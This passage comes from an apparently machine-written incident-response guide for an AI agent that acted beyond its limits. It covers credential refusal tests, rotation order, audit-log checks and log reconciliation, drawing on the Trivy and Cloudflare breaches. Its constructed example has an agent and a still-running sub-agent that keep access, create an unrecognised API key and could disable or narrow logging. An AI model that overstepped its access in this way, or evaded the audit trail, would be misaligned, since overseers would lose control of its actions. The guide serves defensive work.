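| 10:58 | Google refuses it from all three regions for a full minute. | Continue; the required ten minutes haven't passed. |
| 11:06 | Google accepts one request from the United States. | Start the ten minutes again. |
| 11:09–11:11 | Requests from Asia time out with both keys. | Exclude these minutes for Asia. |
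| 11:22 | Thirty minutes have passed since the deletion, with no accepted request since 11:06. | End the test; the key passes. |

A responder who stopped testing after the first refusal from Europe would have concluded at least 13 minutes too early that the key had stopped working. The tester sent the 11:06 request, so it isn't evidence that the agent was still active. But any other copy of the key could also have worked then, so the responders have to check Google's records through at least 11:06.

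They test the OpenAI Admin key with the copy in the secret manager. The AWS role session is harder to test because its only copies were in the runtime and the sub-agent. Even if they recover a copy, they have to test it before the session expires at 11:00. After that, AWS would refuse it anyway, so the refusal wouldn't show whether removing the role's permissions had worked.

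## Rotating credentials the agent held or could read

At 11:22 in the constructed example, the responders finish testing the deleted Google key. The agent has lost all its known access at OpenAI, AWS and Google. The weekly spending report and the room-booking tool have lost their access too, and both need new credentials. Before anyone creates them, the responders have to find out what other secrets the agent could read. If one of those secrets gives access to the place where the company stores its keys, the agent could get the new credentials too.

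### Which credentials count as exposed

An agent can expose a credential in four ways.

| What the agent did | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Used the credential | Action log and audit logs | Replace it |
| Could have read it | Files, environment variables and secret stores open to the agent's account | Replace it, even if no log shows a read |
| Received it in a tool's output | The conversation, the action log and any copies of them | Replace it, and restrict access to those records |
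| Created it | The vendor's current list of keys, compared with the baseline | Delete it; issue a replacement only if a legitimate system now depends on it |

The second row usually contains the most credentials, and people tend to underestimate it. An attack on Trivy, a widely used open-source program that scans software for security weaknesses, provides a useful checklist of places to look. In March 2026, attackers added malware to Trivy that collected secrets from its users' machines. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, reports that the malware read the environment variables of running programs and searched more than 50 file locations, including those holding cloud credentials, database passwords and the history of typed commands. On some machines it also searched the memory of the program running the build. An agent that can run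 commands on a server may be able to look in many of the same places, whatever its task was.

One credential can also give access to others. Responders can find them all by listing every credential the agent could access directly, adding any credentials that those can be used to read or issue, and repeating this for each addition until the list stops growing.

Logs often don't show what the agent read. For example, an action log may record that the agent ran a script but not which files the script opened. Any credential the agent could read at any time between the start of the run and its confirmed end should therefore count as exposed. The only exception is a credential whose reads are all recorded in a log the agent couldn't change, such as a secret manager's access log, if that log shows no read by the agent. Aqua Security gave Trivy's users similar advice without the exception, telling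 them to consider every secret accessible to an affected machine exposed.

Following this rule can be disruptive. A busy server may hold a hundred secrets, and replacing them all could break several systems even if none were stolen. Responders can spread out the work by replacing the most powerful secrets first and leaving low-risk ones, such as a key that can only read public data, until the next day.

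Short-lived credentials can be stolen too. CircleCI's *Reminder*, a notice from a company that runs software builds, describes a build in which the Trivy malware took a temporary pair of AWS credentials, which someone then used to access AWS resources. An expired credential doesn't need to be replaced, but someone still has to check how it was used before it expired.

### The order of rotation

1. Rank the exposed credentials by power. Those that can read or issue other credentials come first, such as a secret manager token or an Admin key. Next come credentials that can change users, permissions or data, and then those that can only read.
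2. Cut every credential that can read or issue others. This step has no overlap period and doesn't wait for replacements.
3. Create the replacements out of the agent's reach. A person should do this under their own name, on a machine the agent never used. The new secret shouldn't go into the old environment variable, where a leftover job could pick it up.
4. Move the dependent systems, using the list of them in the inventory. Each system should get its own key with only the permissions it needs.
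5. Invalidate the remaining old credentials.
6. Check that nothing still uses the old credentials. This takes a refusal test for each one, and a look for failed jobs that nobody had listed as dependent.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on keeping new secrets out of any location an old credential can read until the issuer refuses that credential. Even the replacement for a harmless key can be unsafe if someone saves it in such a location. Sometimes each of two credentials gives access to the other, for instance when a cloud role can read the secret manager and a key in the secret manager can edit the role. Responders then have to revoke both before they replace either.

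Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) recommends revoking all credentials simultaneously before issuing any replacements. This rule from Docker, which distributes packaged software including Trivy, is simpler and stricter than the six steps. Nobody has to work out which credential can read what, which people may well get wrong under pressure, but everything that uses those credentials stops at once. The strict rule is better when nobody is sure what the agent's credentials could reach, but a company with a good inventory can use the six steps with less disruption.

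Step 6 is easy to skip once someone has closed the last ticket. Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, describes an organisation whose credentials were in an archive of material stolen through Trivy and related attacks. The organisation told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had rotated everything. Its disclosure policy permitted testing, so he tried the credentials and found that they still worked. Beaumont didn't name the organisation, and a single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

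### Overlap period or immediate cut

Routine rotation includes an overlap period in which the old and new credentials both work. After an exposure, that period gives whoever copied the old credential more time to use it.

Cisco's *Rotate and Revoke Secrets for the Agent Principal* describes rotation and revocation as separate requests. When an administrator rotates an agent principal's secret, Cisco returns a new one, but the old secret stays valid for 30 days by default. The administrator can change this period with the revokeRotatedAfter setting. A separate request, revokeRotated, revokes the secrets that earlier rotations replaced. Both requests require an access token and the role of configuration manager or tenant administrator.

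Thirty days is generous for routine maintenance, where the main danger is a forgotten program that still uses the old secret. In an incident, a script that has the old secret and sends one request an hour could send 720 more before the secret expires. A responder who sees a new secret in the reply might reasonably think the job is done, so the written procedure for Cisco should always include the second request. The new secret has to exist before the old one is revoked, because revokeRotated applies to secrets already rotated. That order is safe as long as the responder makes both requests from a machine the agent can't read.

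Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, makes the opposite choice for tokens that leak in public. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, describes its arrangement with the code-hosting service GitHub, which scans uploaded code for Cloudflare tokens. If GitHub finds one in a public repository, Cloudflare revokes it automatically and then emails the owner, who has to create a new one. If the repository is private, GitHub only notifies the owner, who decides what to do. The program that used a leaked public token stops without warning, but that seems acceptable because anyone on the internet can copy the token.

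Changing a credential abruptly can do a lot of damage, though. In January 2023, updates at Cloudflare overwrote service tokens that its own products used, causing an outage that affected WARP, Zero Trust products, image hosting and storage. Staff ended most of the outage by restoring the original token values, but another mistaken update brought part of it back for seven minutes. After an exposure, restoring the original values would also make the agent's copy work again. Responders who revoke a credential immediately should therefore have the replacement procedure ready, even if they haven't yet created the replacement.

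| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Routine rotation, no sign of exposure | Overlap of days or weeks |
| Exposed credential that can read or issue others | Immediate cut |
| Exposed credential that can change users, permissions or data | Immediate cut, unless the outage would do more harm than the agent could |
| Exposed credential that can only read unimportant data | Overlap of an hour or so, with a fixed end |
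| Exposed credential that nobody seems to use | Immediate cut |

### Trivy, February and March 2026

The attack on Trivy's users was possible because an earlier rotation had failed. Trivy's developers built and published new versions using automated GitHub workflows that had access to powerful credentials. The times below are in UTC, and most come from Aqua Security's account and the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

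| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | An attacker exploits a misconfigured workflow and takes a privileged access token. |
| 1 March | The attacker deletes many of Trivy's published releases. The Trivy team discloses the incident and replaces credentials, over what turns out to be a few days. |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attacker returns with working credentials and begins publishing a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirects 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool, so that existing users receive the malware. |
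| 19 March, 20:38 | The Trivy team identifies the attack and begins removing the malicious files. One affected tool stays available until about 05:40 the next morning. |
| 22 March | The attacker publishes two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, and makes some of Aqua Security's internal code public. |
| 23 March | The last malicious versions disappear from Docker Hub at about 01:40. |

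The token the attacker took in February was hard to replace quickly. At least 33 workflows across the organisation used it, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026). Proulx first reported that nobody had rotated the token, then corrected himself when another researcher noticed a scheduled job that depended on it. The job failed six times in a row from 28 February and worked again on the evening of 1 March, which would fit a rotation that broke the job until someone gave it the new token.

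If so, the timing is odd. Robert's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* cites a timeline from Trivy's lead maintainer in which the mass deletion of releases began at 00:14 on 1 March, after the job had started to fail. The attacker may have had a second credential by then, or the old token may have kept working after it was replaced.

Two explanations compete for how the attacker got back in on 19 March.

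The first is that the team missed a credential. Aqua Security says the rotation was incomplete and the attacker kept access through credentials that were still valid. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), a security company's reconstruction published in August, draws on a later chronology from Aqua. In that chronology, the team revoked on 1 March the credentials it knew about, but activity continued through another user's token. The same token appeared again in the attack of 19 March.

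The second explanation is that the attacker stole the replacement credentials. According to GitHub's advisory, the rotation was not "atomic", meaning that the team didn't revoke all the credentials at the same moment. Until the team finished, the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to read the new secrets. The advisory uses the word "could", and the Trivy team was just as cautious, writing in a statement quoted by Snyk that the attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

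| Claim about the Trivy rotation | Standing |
|---|---|
| The team didn't revoke all credentials at the same time, and the rotation took a few days. | Established; the official advisory states it. |
| At least one old credential still worked afterwards. | Established by Aqua Security's own investigation. |
| The token used on 19 March had already been active after the rotation of 1 March. | Reported by CloudSEK from Aqua's chronology. |
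| A token stayed usable for about 20 days after the rotation. | Inferred; CloudSEK presents the figure as its own reconstruction. |
| The attacker used an old token to read new secrets. | Possible, but neither Aqua nor the advisory confirms it. |

The missed token looks like the stronger explanation, because it accounts for the attacker's return without any theft of new secrets. The attacker may also have used the missed token and stolen new secrets. The difference matters to a company planning its own procedure, because a better order of rotation would have protected the new secrets but wouldn't have revealed a token that nobody had listed. Docker's rule of revoking everything simultaneously has the same limit, since a company can only revoke the credentials it has listed.

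The list also has to grow during the response. The malicious build of 19 March ran with the project's publishing credentials, so it exposed them again. According to Proulx, they included a Docker Hub token and the private key that Trivy's developers used to sign some of their packages. That signing key dated from 2019, and on 20 March users could still download the matching public key from Trivy's website. According to the advisory, the attacker published the versions of 22 March with Docker Hub credentials from a separate compromise. CloudSEK also reports that a previously unsuspected service account was active in 43 repositories that day. Replacing only the credentials from the February list would have missed both.

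The maintainer itaysk (2026) reported in a closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, that the project had eventually reset all its credentials and that no previously issued credential was still valid.

### Cloudflare, November 2023

An older case shows that a rotation can fail because of a few missed credentials. In October 2023, an attacker broke into Okta, the sign-in company, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare set out to rotate them all, but Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed four: one service token and the credentials of three service accounts.

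Staff had left these four credentials alone because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. That reason is understandable but bad. Revoking an unused credential does no harm, and if the credential turns out to be in use, the resulting failure reveals a dependency the company didn't know about.

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker the next day. One of the four credentials belonged to a service account with administrative access to the bug tracker. On 16 November, the intruder used it to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if someone removed the service account. On 22 November, the intruder installed a remote-control program.

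| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:00 | An automated alert reports that the service account has joined an administrators' group. |
| 16:35 | Responders deactivate the service account. |
| 17:23 | They find and deactivate the user account that the intruder had created. |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder. |
| 11:59 | Responders remove the remote-control program. |

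The intruder's last known activity came more than 18 hours after responders had deactivated the credential that had given the intruder administrative access.

Cloudflare's second rotation was far broader than its first. The company replaced every production credential, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder. It reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from a new data centre in Brazil back to the manufacturers. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. The most urgent work lasted until 5 January.

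The intruder had packaged 76 code repositories on a server, and Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left its network. So it treated the repositories as stolen, searched them for secrets and replaced the ones it found, including strongly encrypted ones.

Prince and colleagues wrote about their own company, but the security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. It is hard to judge whether Cloudflare needed to replace all 5,000 credentials, because it believed at the time, and later confirmed, that the intruder's access had been limited. An effort on that scale would probably be excessive for a small company with one misbehaving agent. The four missed credentials are a more useful lesson, because any company can make a similar mistake.

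The intruder also read internal tickets about secret rotation and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. Responders should therefore keep their list of exposed credentials, and their progress through it, somewhere the agent can't read.

### The order in the constructed example

At 11:25 in the constructed example, the responders search the agent's server and find a file containing a token for the company's secret manager. The inventory had missed it because staff had listed only the environment variables. The agent's program used the token at startup to fetch the OpenAI Admin key, but the token can read the whole folder for automated tools, including the read-only key for the baseline exports. The sub-agent ran on the same server, and nobody has yet confirmed that it has stopped.

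| Order | Credential | Action in the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret manager token | Revoke it at 11:26 and test until the secret manager refuses it. Nothing else uses it, so it needs no replacement for now. |
| 2 | AWS role | Stop the agent's program from assuming the role. The old session expired at 11:00, so there is no secret to replace. |
| 3 | OpenAI Admin key, deleted at 10:40 | Check the current Admin keys against the 09:50 baseline. Then create a key for the spending report, with only the permissions that the report needs. |
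| 4 | Read-only key for baseline exports | Create a new key, run one export with it and delete the old key within the hour. |
| Any time | Google key, deleted at 10:52 | Create a key that works only with the service the room-booking tool needs, and save it only on that tool's server. |

The responders can rotate the Google key right away, because the secret manager token can't read the booking tool's server and the agent never had access to that server. This helps because the booking tool is the only system whose users have noticed an outage. The spending report runs once a week, so it can wait until the responders have finished the first two steps. Only the export key gets an overlap, because it can't change anything and the responders may need another export soon.

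Now suppose that the security lead wants the spending report working again and starts with the Admin key.

| Time | Event in the constructed example, with the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 11:26 | The security lead creates a new Admin key and saves it in the secret manager, in the same entry as the old one. |
| 11:28 | The sub-agent, which is still running, uses the token from the file to read that entry. |
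| 11:40 | The responders revoke the secret manager token. |
| 11:45 | They test the old Admin key, and OpenAI refuses it on every route. |

The sub-agent has had a working Admin key since 11:28, and revoking the token at 11:40 did not disable that key. If the security lead copied the old key's permissions, the sub-agent can again invite users and create more keys. Every item on the responders' list still looks finished, because OpenAI rejects the old key, the new key works and the token is revoked.

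The secret manager's access log, if the company keeps one, would show the read at 11:28. Without that log, the rule for unrecorded reads applies to the new key as well, and the key counts as exposed because the old credential still worked and gave access to it. The responders would have to delete the new key, look for anything someone had created with it, and issue a third key.

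## Checking that the audit records are complete and attributable

By 11:40 in the constructed example, the responders have revoked the secret manager token and are replacing the remaining exposed keys. They also have to find out what the agent did before it lost access, and the vendors' audit logs are the main evidence. If entries are missing, the responders could overlook a new user or key. Before they rely on a log, it should pass four checks:

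1. Coverage. The vendor records the types of event that matter, and did so for the whole period in which the agent could act.
2. Delivery. Late entries have arrived.
3. Integrity. Nobody has changed or deleted any entries.
4. Attribution. A reviewer can trace each entry to one credential and one run.

The company's own action log needs the same checks. The agent's program should send each entry to storage that the agent can't change, and number them in order so that a missing number reveals a lost entry.

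### Which events the log covers

A company that turns on audit logging for OpenAI's API Platform only after an incident can't count on getting earlier entries. Once logging is on, an owner can turn it off only by contacting OpenAI Support, which makes it hard for an agent to stop the logging even if it controls an owner's account.

OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 59 event types, including changes to users, keys, service accounts and roles. The log leaves out the content of requests to models. If an agent creates a service account and someone uses that account's key to send customer data to a model, the log can show the new account but not the data.

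Some administrative changes may be missing too. Webhooks and spend limits don't appear in any of the 59 types, and no type is specific to Admin keys. A new Admin key may be recorded under the general event for new API keys, but a company should check this in a drill.

Responders can also overlook entries that are in the log. OpenAI assigns every action taken with an Admin key to the organisation's default project, so a search limited to a payroll project could miss a change that an agent made to it with such a key. OpenAI's sample code for reading the log requests only ten entries, so investigators who copy it need to extend it to fetch the rest.

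Coverage at other vendors depends on the customer's settings and plan. CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, delivers only events that match the customer's settings, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. A company can set up separate deliveries, called trails, for requests that read data and requests that change it, so a reviewer who opens only the read-only trail will see none of the agent's changes. Customers on GitHub's Free and Team plans can't see API activity, according to GitHub's guide to investigation tools. Enterprise customers can stream their audit log to their own systems, but the stream omits API requests unless someone has turned on the setting to include them.

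### Delivery and retention

A recent audit entry may be missing because it hasn't arrived yet, and an old one because the vendor no longer keeps it. Google publishes the delay and retention periods for Google Workspace. AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* for its China service covers retention there.

| Service | Time until an entry appears | How long entries remain available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API Platform | Not given in the API reference | No guaranteed period |
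| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | Indefinitely by default, in the customer's own storage |
| Google Workspace, administrator events | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
| Google Workspace, app token events | A couple of hours | 6 months |

Audit records can arrive later than the published delays. The AWS FAQ gives 15 minutes as the typical CloudTrail delay, and Google warns that some Workspace events may arrive later than stated or, in rare cases, never.

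OpenAI keeps its audit logs on a best-effort basis and doesn't delete them after a short fixed period, but it doesn't promise that they will stay available. It advises customers who need the logs to meet their own retention rules to export copies. If a company's agents hold Admin keys, it is sensible to export the logs daily and again as soon as an incident begins.

GitHub keeps most events in an enterprise's audit log for 180 days, but keeps Git events, which include code downloads and uploads, for only seven (*What are audit logs?*). If a company notices a problem ten days after an agent downloaded code, it can no longer see what the agent downloaded unless it has its own copy of the log.

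Responders should count the log's delivery delay from the last accepted request, which may come well after they ordered the stop. If an agent in Google Workspace gives an outside app access at 10:30, the log entry may not appear until about 12:30, so an export at 11:00 could easily miss it. The company should export the log again after the expected delay, and once more the next day.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes an "addendum" field, which marks some late entries and gives the reason for the delay or correction. A correction also includes the original entry's identifier, so a reviewer can avoid counting one request twice. If the customer's storage is unreachable, AWS keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days, so evidence may arrive weeks after the incident.

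Changes to the logging settings also take time to apply. CloudTrail keeps using the last known configuration until a change to a trail has propagated, according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail*. A company that expands its logging during an incident should therefore confirm when the new types of entry begin to appear.

### Whether anyone has altered the log

OpenAI describes its audit log as immutable, and its Admin API can't delete data OpenAI has logged for audit or security. Customers have to trust OpenAI on this, because the entries contain no signature for customers to check. Google also doesn't let Workspace administrators delete log data.

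An exported copy needs the same protection from the agent as the baseline does. Comparing the copy with a fresh export would reveal any missing entries, if the vendor still has the originals.

AWS lets customers check CloudTrail files themselves. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes the process:

1. CloudTrail calculates a hash for each log file. This is a short value computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different hash.
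2. Every hour, CloudTrail lists the hashes of the newly delivered files in a digest file.
3. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links them in a chain.
4. The customer runs a command that recalculates the hashes and checks the signatures.

Enabling this feature doesn't perform step 4, so a company can collect digests for years without checking one. The check detects changes and deletions but can't restore missing records.

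The chain also helps find periods missing from the records. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail delivers a digest even after an hour with no activity, so a missing one needs an explanation. If someone stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest covering the remaining log files, which can include the record of the stop. The first digest after a restart doesn't refer to an earlier one. AWS may also deliver digests out of order after a fault, and the chain then looks broken until the rest arrive.

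OpenAI's log has no comparable chain, and its reference doesn't describe the entry identifiers as consecutive. Reviewers can only check for missing entries by finding unusually quiet periods and comparing them with what staff and other programs were doing at the time.

Responders also need to confirm that the agent couldn't interfere with the logging. On AWS, they should check whether any of its credentials allowed it to stop or edit a CloudTrail trail, or to delete files from the log storage. If the agent could edit permissions, it may have been able to give itself these rights. In a drill, a tester can use the agent's role to try to stop a spare trail, and AWS should deny the request.

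### Tracing an entry to a credential and a run

Each entry in OpenAI's log can identify the actor as a signed-in session or an API key. For a key, it can include the key's tracking ID and the associated user or service account. The log has no field for the agent's run, and it has a network address field only for signed-in sessions, so it can't distinguish agents that share an Admin key, even if they run on different servers.

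SC Media describes a similar problem with an agent that processes expense reports. The log shows that the agent's account called the expenses service, but not whose report led to the call.

Sub-agents cause the same difficulty when they use the main agent's identity. On AWS, the program that starts a sub-agent can open a separate role session with a distinctive name, which appears in the log. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* also describes a "source identity", which records the original identity behind a request even when one role session opens another. The log may omit the access key's identifier for security reasons, so the inventory should include session names too. A session name is weaker evidence if the agent can choose it, because the agent could copy another agent's name.

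GitHub's log entries for AI agents can include the agent's session identifier and the name of the person who started the action, according to GitHub's guide to these events. For other programs, GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how to find every event linked to a token by searching for the token's hash. Responders need the token or its hash to do this, so they should save the hash before destroying their last copy of the token.

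Deleting a key can make its requests harder to attribute. While testing deleted Google keys, Leon looked at Google Cloud's graph of traffic by credential. Accepted requests had their own line, but rejected ones appeared under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN". Requests made with another key, deleted days earlier, appeared under the same label. Traffic under this label could therefore come from an intruder or from a forgotten program with an old key.

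In the constructed example, the UNKNOWN group would include the responders' refusal tests and the room-booking tool's failed requests, with any attempts by the agent mixed in. The accepted requests are more important because they could have changed or exposed something, but the responders also have to identify their own tests among them.

### The planted-change test

The harmless change that tests a baseline export can also test a log's coverage, delivery and attribution, with a few additions.

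1. Choose a change that the agent could make, such as creating an empty project with a unique name.
2. Make the change with a test credential of the same type as the agent's. A change made through the vendor's website may produce a different kind of entry.
3. Write down the time, the new object's identifier and the credential's identifier.
4. Export the log repeatedly until the entry appears, using the script that responders would use in an incident.
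5. Check the details in the entry. Then undo the change and look for the record of that too.

One test covers only one event type, so the company should repeat it for users, roles, keys and service accounts. It should also run each test several times, since a single result gives little idea of how much the delay varies.

Planting one change before the agent's run and another afterwards shows that logging worked at both times, but it could have stopped in between. A script can narrow this gap by renaming a test project at regular intervals. If the script makes a change every i minutes and the log loses everything for d minutes, starting at a random time, the chance that at least one planted change is missing is:

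min(1, d / i)

If a script makes a change every 15 minutes, a five-minute gap in the audit records has a one in three chance of showing up, and a gap of 15 minutes or more always will. The script needs its own credential, and the agent mustn't be able to edit the script. It would add 96 entries a day, so reviewers need an easy way to filter them out.

### Empty logs and failed checks

A log search can come back empty even if the agent made changes. Logging may have been off, the vendor may not record that type of event, or the entries may be late or past their retention period. The reviewer may also have searched the wrong project. If a change made deliberately as a test appears in the same search, the log and the search are working now, but the agent's earlier changes may still have gone unrecorded.

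An empty CloudTrail digest is stronger evidence because AWS signs it. It can show that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given hour. It doesn't show whether events outside the trail's coverage occurred, and entries for that hour may still arrive later.

The right response depends on which check has failed:

| Failed check | What responders can conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The recorded events happened, but there may be others. | Compare the vendor's current settings with the baseline. |
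| Delivery | The result is provisional. | Export the log again later. |
| Integrity | Entries from the affected period may be false or missing. | Get a fresh copy from the vendor. |
| Attribution | The change happened, but its source is uncertain. | Treat it as the agent's until someone can explain it. |

If the next step doesn't settle the question, the result for that log is "cannot be determined". The vendor's support staff may be able to help. For example, OpenAI keeps its own record of authenticated Admin API requests, but a company shouldn't assume it can get a copy.

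In the constructed example, the security lead creates an empty OpenAI project at 11:45, using a temporary Admin key on a clean machine. The entry appears at 11:49. By 12:15, the responders have these results:

| Vendor | Result in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logging was on before the run, and the three invitations from 10:31 appear in the log. The entries identify the Admin key, but the agent, the job queue and the spending report all used it. |
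| AWS | The chain of digests is unbroken. The main agent and the sub-agent used the same role session, so their entries look alike. |
| Google | Rejected requests are all under UNKNOWN. The accepted ones include the responders' own tests. |

In AWS, the responders also have to review the trail's settings. The agent's role could change staff access settings, so the agent might have given itself or another account permission to edit the trail. An unbroken chain wouldn't reveal a change that made CloudTrail record fewer types of event.

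## Comparing vendor-side changes with the agent's action log

By 12:15 in the constructed example, the responders know how far they can rely on each vendor's audit log. They can now account for what the agent changed by comparing its action log with the audit logs, and the vendors' current settings with the baseline.

### The comparison step by step

1. Fix the period. It starts with the last baseline export before the run. It ends, separately for each vendor, when the vendor stopped accepting the last of the agent's credentials.
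2. Convert both logs to the same fields: time, credential, operation, object and result. Each row should describe one change. If a single tool call ran a script that changed 300 roles, it needs 300 rows, otherwise 299 of the vendor's entries will have no partner.
3. Match by request identifier. Some vendors return an identifier with each reply and put the same one in the audit log. If the runtime saved it, this match is close to certain.
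4. Match the remaining entries by object and time. Two entries belong together if they have the same credential, operation and object, and their times are close enough. Use each entry only once.
5. Classify the entries left over in either log.
6. Compare the vendor's present state with the baseline.
7. If any step turns up a credential that still works, revoke it, extend the period to the time when the vendor refuses it, and repeat the comparison.

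Step 2 usually takes the most work because the two logs record the same event differently. The table shows one invitation from the constructed example.

| Field | Action log | Audit log | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:07:12 by the server's clock | 10:07:14 by the vendor's clock | Both times |
| Credential | Name of an environment variable | The key's tracking ID | The key's name in the inventory |
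| Operation | A tool called "invite_user" | Invitation sent | Create invitation |
| Object | An email address | An invitation identifier | Both |
| Result | Success | Change recorded | Success |

The object field is hard to match because one log may record an email address and the other an invitation identifier. The vendor's reply to the original call can link the two, so the runtime should save replies, with any secrets removed.

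For step 4, the reviewer has to decide how close two times must be. A simple rule is:

|t_v − t_a − d| ≤ w

Here t_a is the time in the action log, t_v is the time in the audit log, d is the usual value of t_v - t_a, and w is the tolerance. The pairs from step 3 can be used to calculate d, for instance by taking their median difference. If d is 2 seconds and w is 10 seconds, an action at 10:07:12 can match an audit entry from 10:07:04 to 10:07:24.

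A wide time tolerance may match the agent's change with someone else's change to the same object. A narrow one leaves genuine pairs unmatched, but this is the safer error because it adds work without hiding any changes. If an entry has two possible matches, a person should choose between them. Matched entries must also agree on the result. If the action log shows a failure but the audit log shows a change, the entry should be classed as an unknown outcome.

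### Why both comparisons are necessary

Comparing only the settings would miss any change the agent later reversed. For example, an agent might add an outside address to a group at 10:05 and remove it at 10:09. The group would match the baseline again, and only the logs would show that for four minutes an outsider could read whatever the group's members can read.

Comparing only the logs would miss changes that the vendor doesn't record, such as new webhooks at OpenAI. The logs also make it tedious to work out which changes are still in effect, because one user's role may have changed five times.

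| Audit log | Present state | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a change | Differs from the baseline | An ordinary change that is still in force |
| Shows a change | Same as the baseline | Someone reversed the change; find out what happened in between |
| Shows nothing | Differs from the baseline | The log has a gap, or the vendor doesn't record this kind of change |
| Shows nothing | Same as the baseline | Probably no change, though an unrecorded change that someone reversed would look the same |

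In a busy account, the present state will differ from the baseline in many places because staff have been working too. A script can separate out the unrecorded changes by applying every entry in the audit log to a copy of the baseline:

U = P △ apply(B, L)

The script applies the logged changes to the baseline in order, then lists the settings that differ between the result and the vendor's present state. Suppose the baseline has 40 users and the log shows three additions and one removal. The vendor should now list 42 users. If it lists 43, someone added a user without a log entry. The script should also compare names, because an unrecorded addition and an unrecorded removal would leave the total at 42.

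This calculation needs log entries that include the new value. If a vendor records only that a role changed, the reviewer has to look up the current role and ask someone whether it is right. Neither comparison shows what the agent read or copied.

### The 240 and 243 changes in the constructed example

At 12:20 in the constructed example, the responders export the logs. The action log lists 240 attempted changes. The vendors' audit logs list 243 in total, excluding changes that colleagues have confirmed making under their own names. The responders need this confirmation because a user the agent had invited would also appear under their own name.

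After steps 3 and 4, 236 entries match. The totals differ by only three, but 11 entries have no partner.

| Found only in | Number | What the responders find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | 2 | The vendor refused the requests because the credential lacked the permission | No change |
| Action log | 1 | The request timed out, and the object is as it was | No change |
| Action log | 1 | The audit entry appears in the 13:00 export | Matched |
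| Audit log | 3 | The sub-agent's own log contains the same changes | Explained |
| Audit log | 2 | The vendor removed two group memberships automatically when the agent deleted a user | Explained |
| Audit log | 1 | The colleague who maintains the spending report used the same Admin key to archive a project | Explained |
| Audit log | 1 | OpenAI has a new API key that nobody recognises | Unexplained |

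The responders needed the sub-agent's log because AWS recorded both agents under one role session. They found the colleague's change only by asking everyone with access to the shared Admin key.

The match rate is 236 out of 243, or about 97%, but it means very little because it gives a renamed test project the same weight as a working credential. Another 2,000 harmless changes, all matched, would have raised the rate to 99.7% with the same unknown key still active. The missing entries also aren't a random sample, because an agent's log is most likely to omit changes made outside its normal tools, and those changes deserve the most suspicion.

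According to the audit log, someone used the Admin key at 10:12 to issue the new API key to an existing service account. The agent may have done this in a script, with the action log recording only that the script started. The responders have already compared the Admin keys with the baseline, but that comparison didn't cover ordinary API keys like this one. They revoke the new key at 12:30 and begin a refusal test.

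The key had been usable since 10:12, so the period for OpenAI now runs until OpenAI refuses the key, almost two hours longer than the responders had assumed. They also have to check the company's usage figures, because OpenAI's audit log doesn't contain requests to models. Even after the key is revoked, the fifth condition for complete revocation isn't met until someone can say who created the key and why.

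Someone also has to review the matched entries and decide whether the company wants each change, because a match shows only that the two records agree. The 236 matches include the three invitations of 10:31, which OpenAI accepted after the operator had ordered the stop. They match because the queue program writes to the same action log as the agent.

### Which changes to check first

Matching two long logs can take hours, and responders shouldn't wait for it before looking for ways someone could regain access. Comparing the vendor's current lists with the baseline is quicker. Responders should check seven kinds of change first, because these can give someone access later, send data out or hide other changes.

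| Kind of change | What to look for | Why it is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and service accounts | Anything absent from the baseline; old keys with new permissions | They work without the agent |
| Users and invitations | Outside addresses; invitations that nobody has accepted yet | An invitee can join after the incident |
| Roles and groups | New owners and administrators; new members of powerful groups | An ordinary account gains power without looking new |
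| App grants | Unknown applications; wider permissions for known ones | The application can obtain new tokens |
| Webhooks | New or changed destination addresses | The vendor keeps sending data, with no further request from anyone |
| Schedules | New jobs; changed times or commands | The vendor may run them days later |
| Logging settings | Disabled logging; fewer recorded events; a new destination | Everything else in the comparison depends on them |

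It makes sense to check logging settings first, because the check is short and a bad result changes how useful the remaining checks are. After that, the order in the table is reasonable for most vendors. A company whose webhooks carry customer data might move webhooks to the top.

If the baseline leaves out one of these kinds of object, responders have to go through every existing object of that kind and find someone who recognises it. This is slow for user accounts but usually manageable for webhooks, because most companies have only a few.

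### Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions

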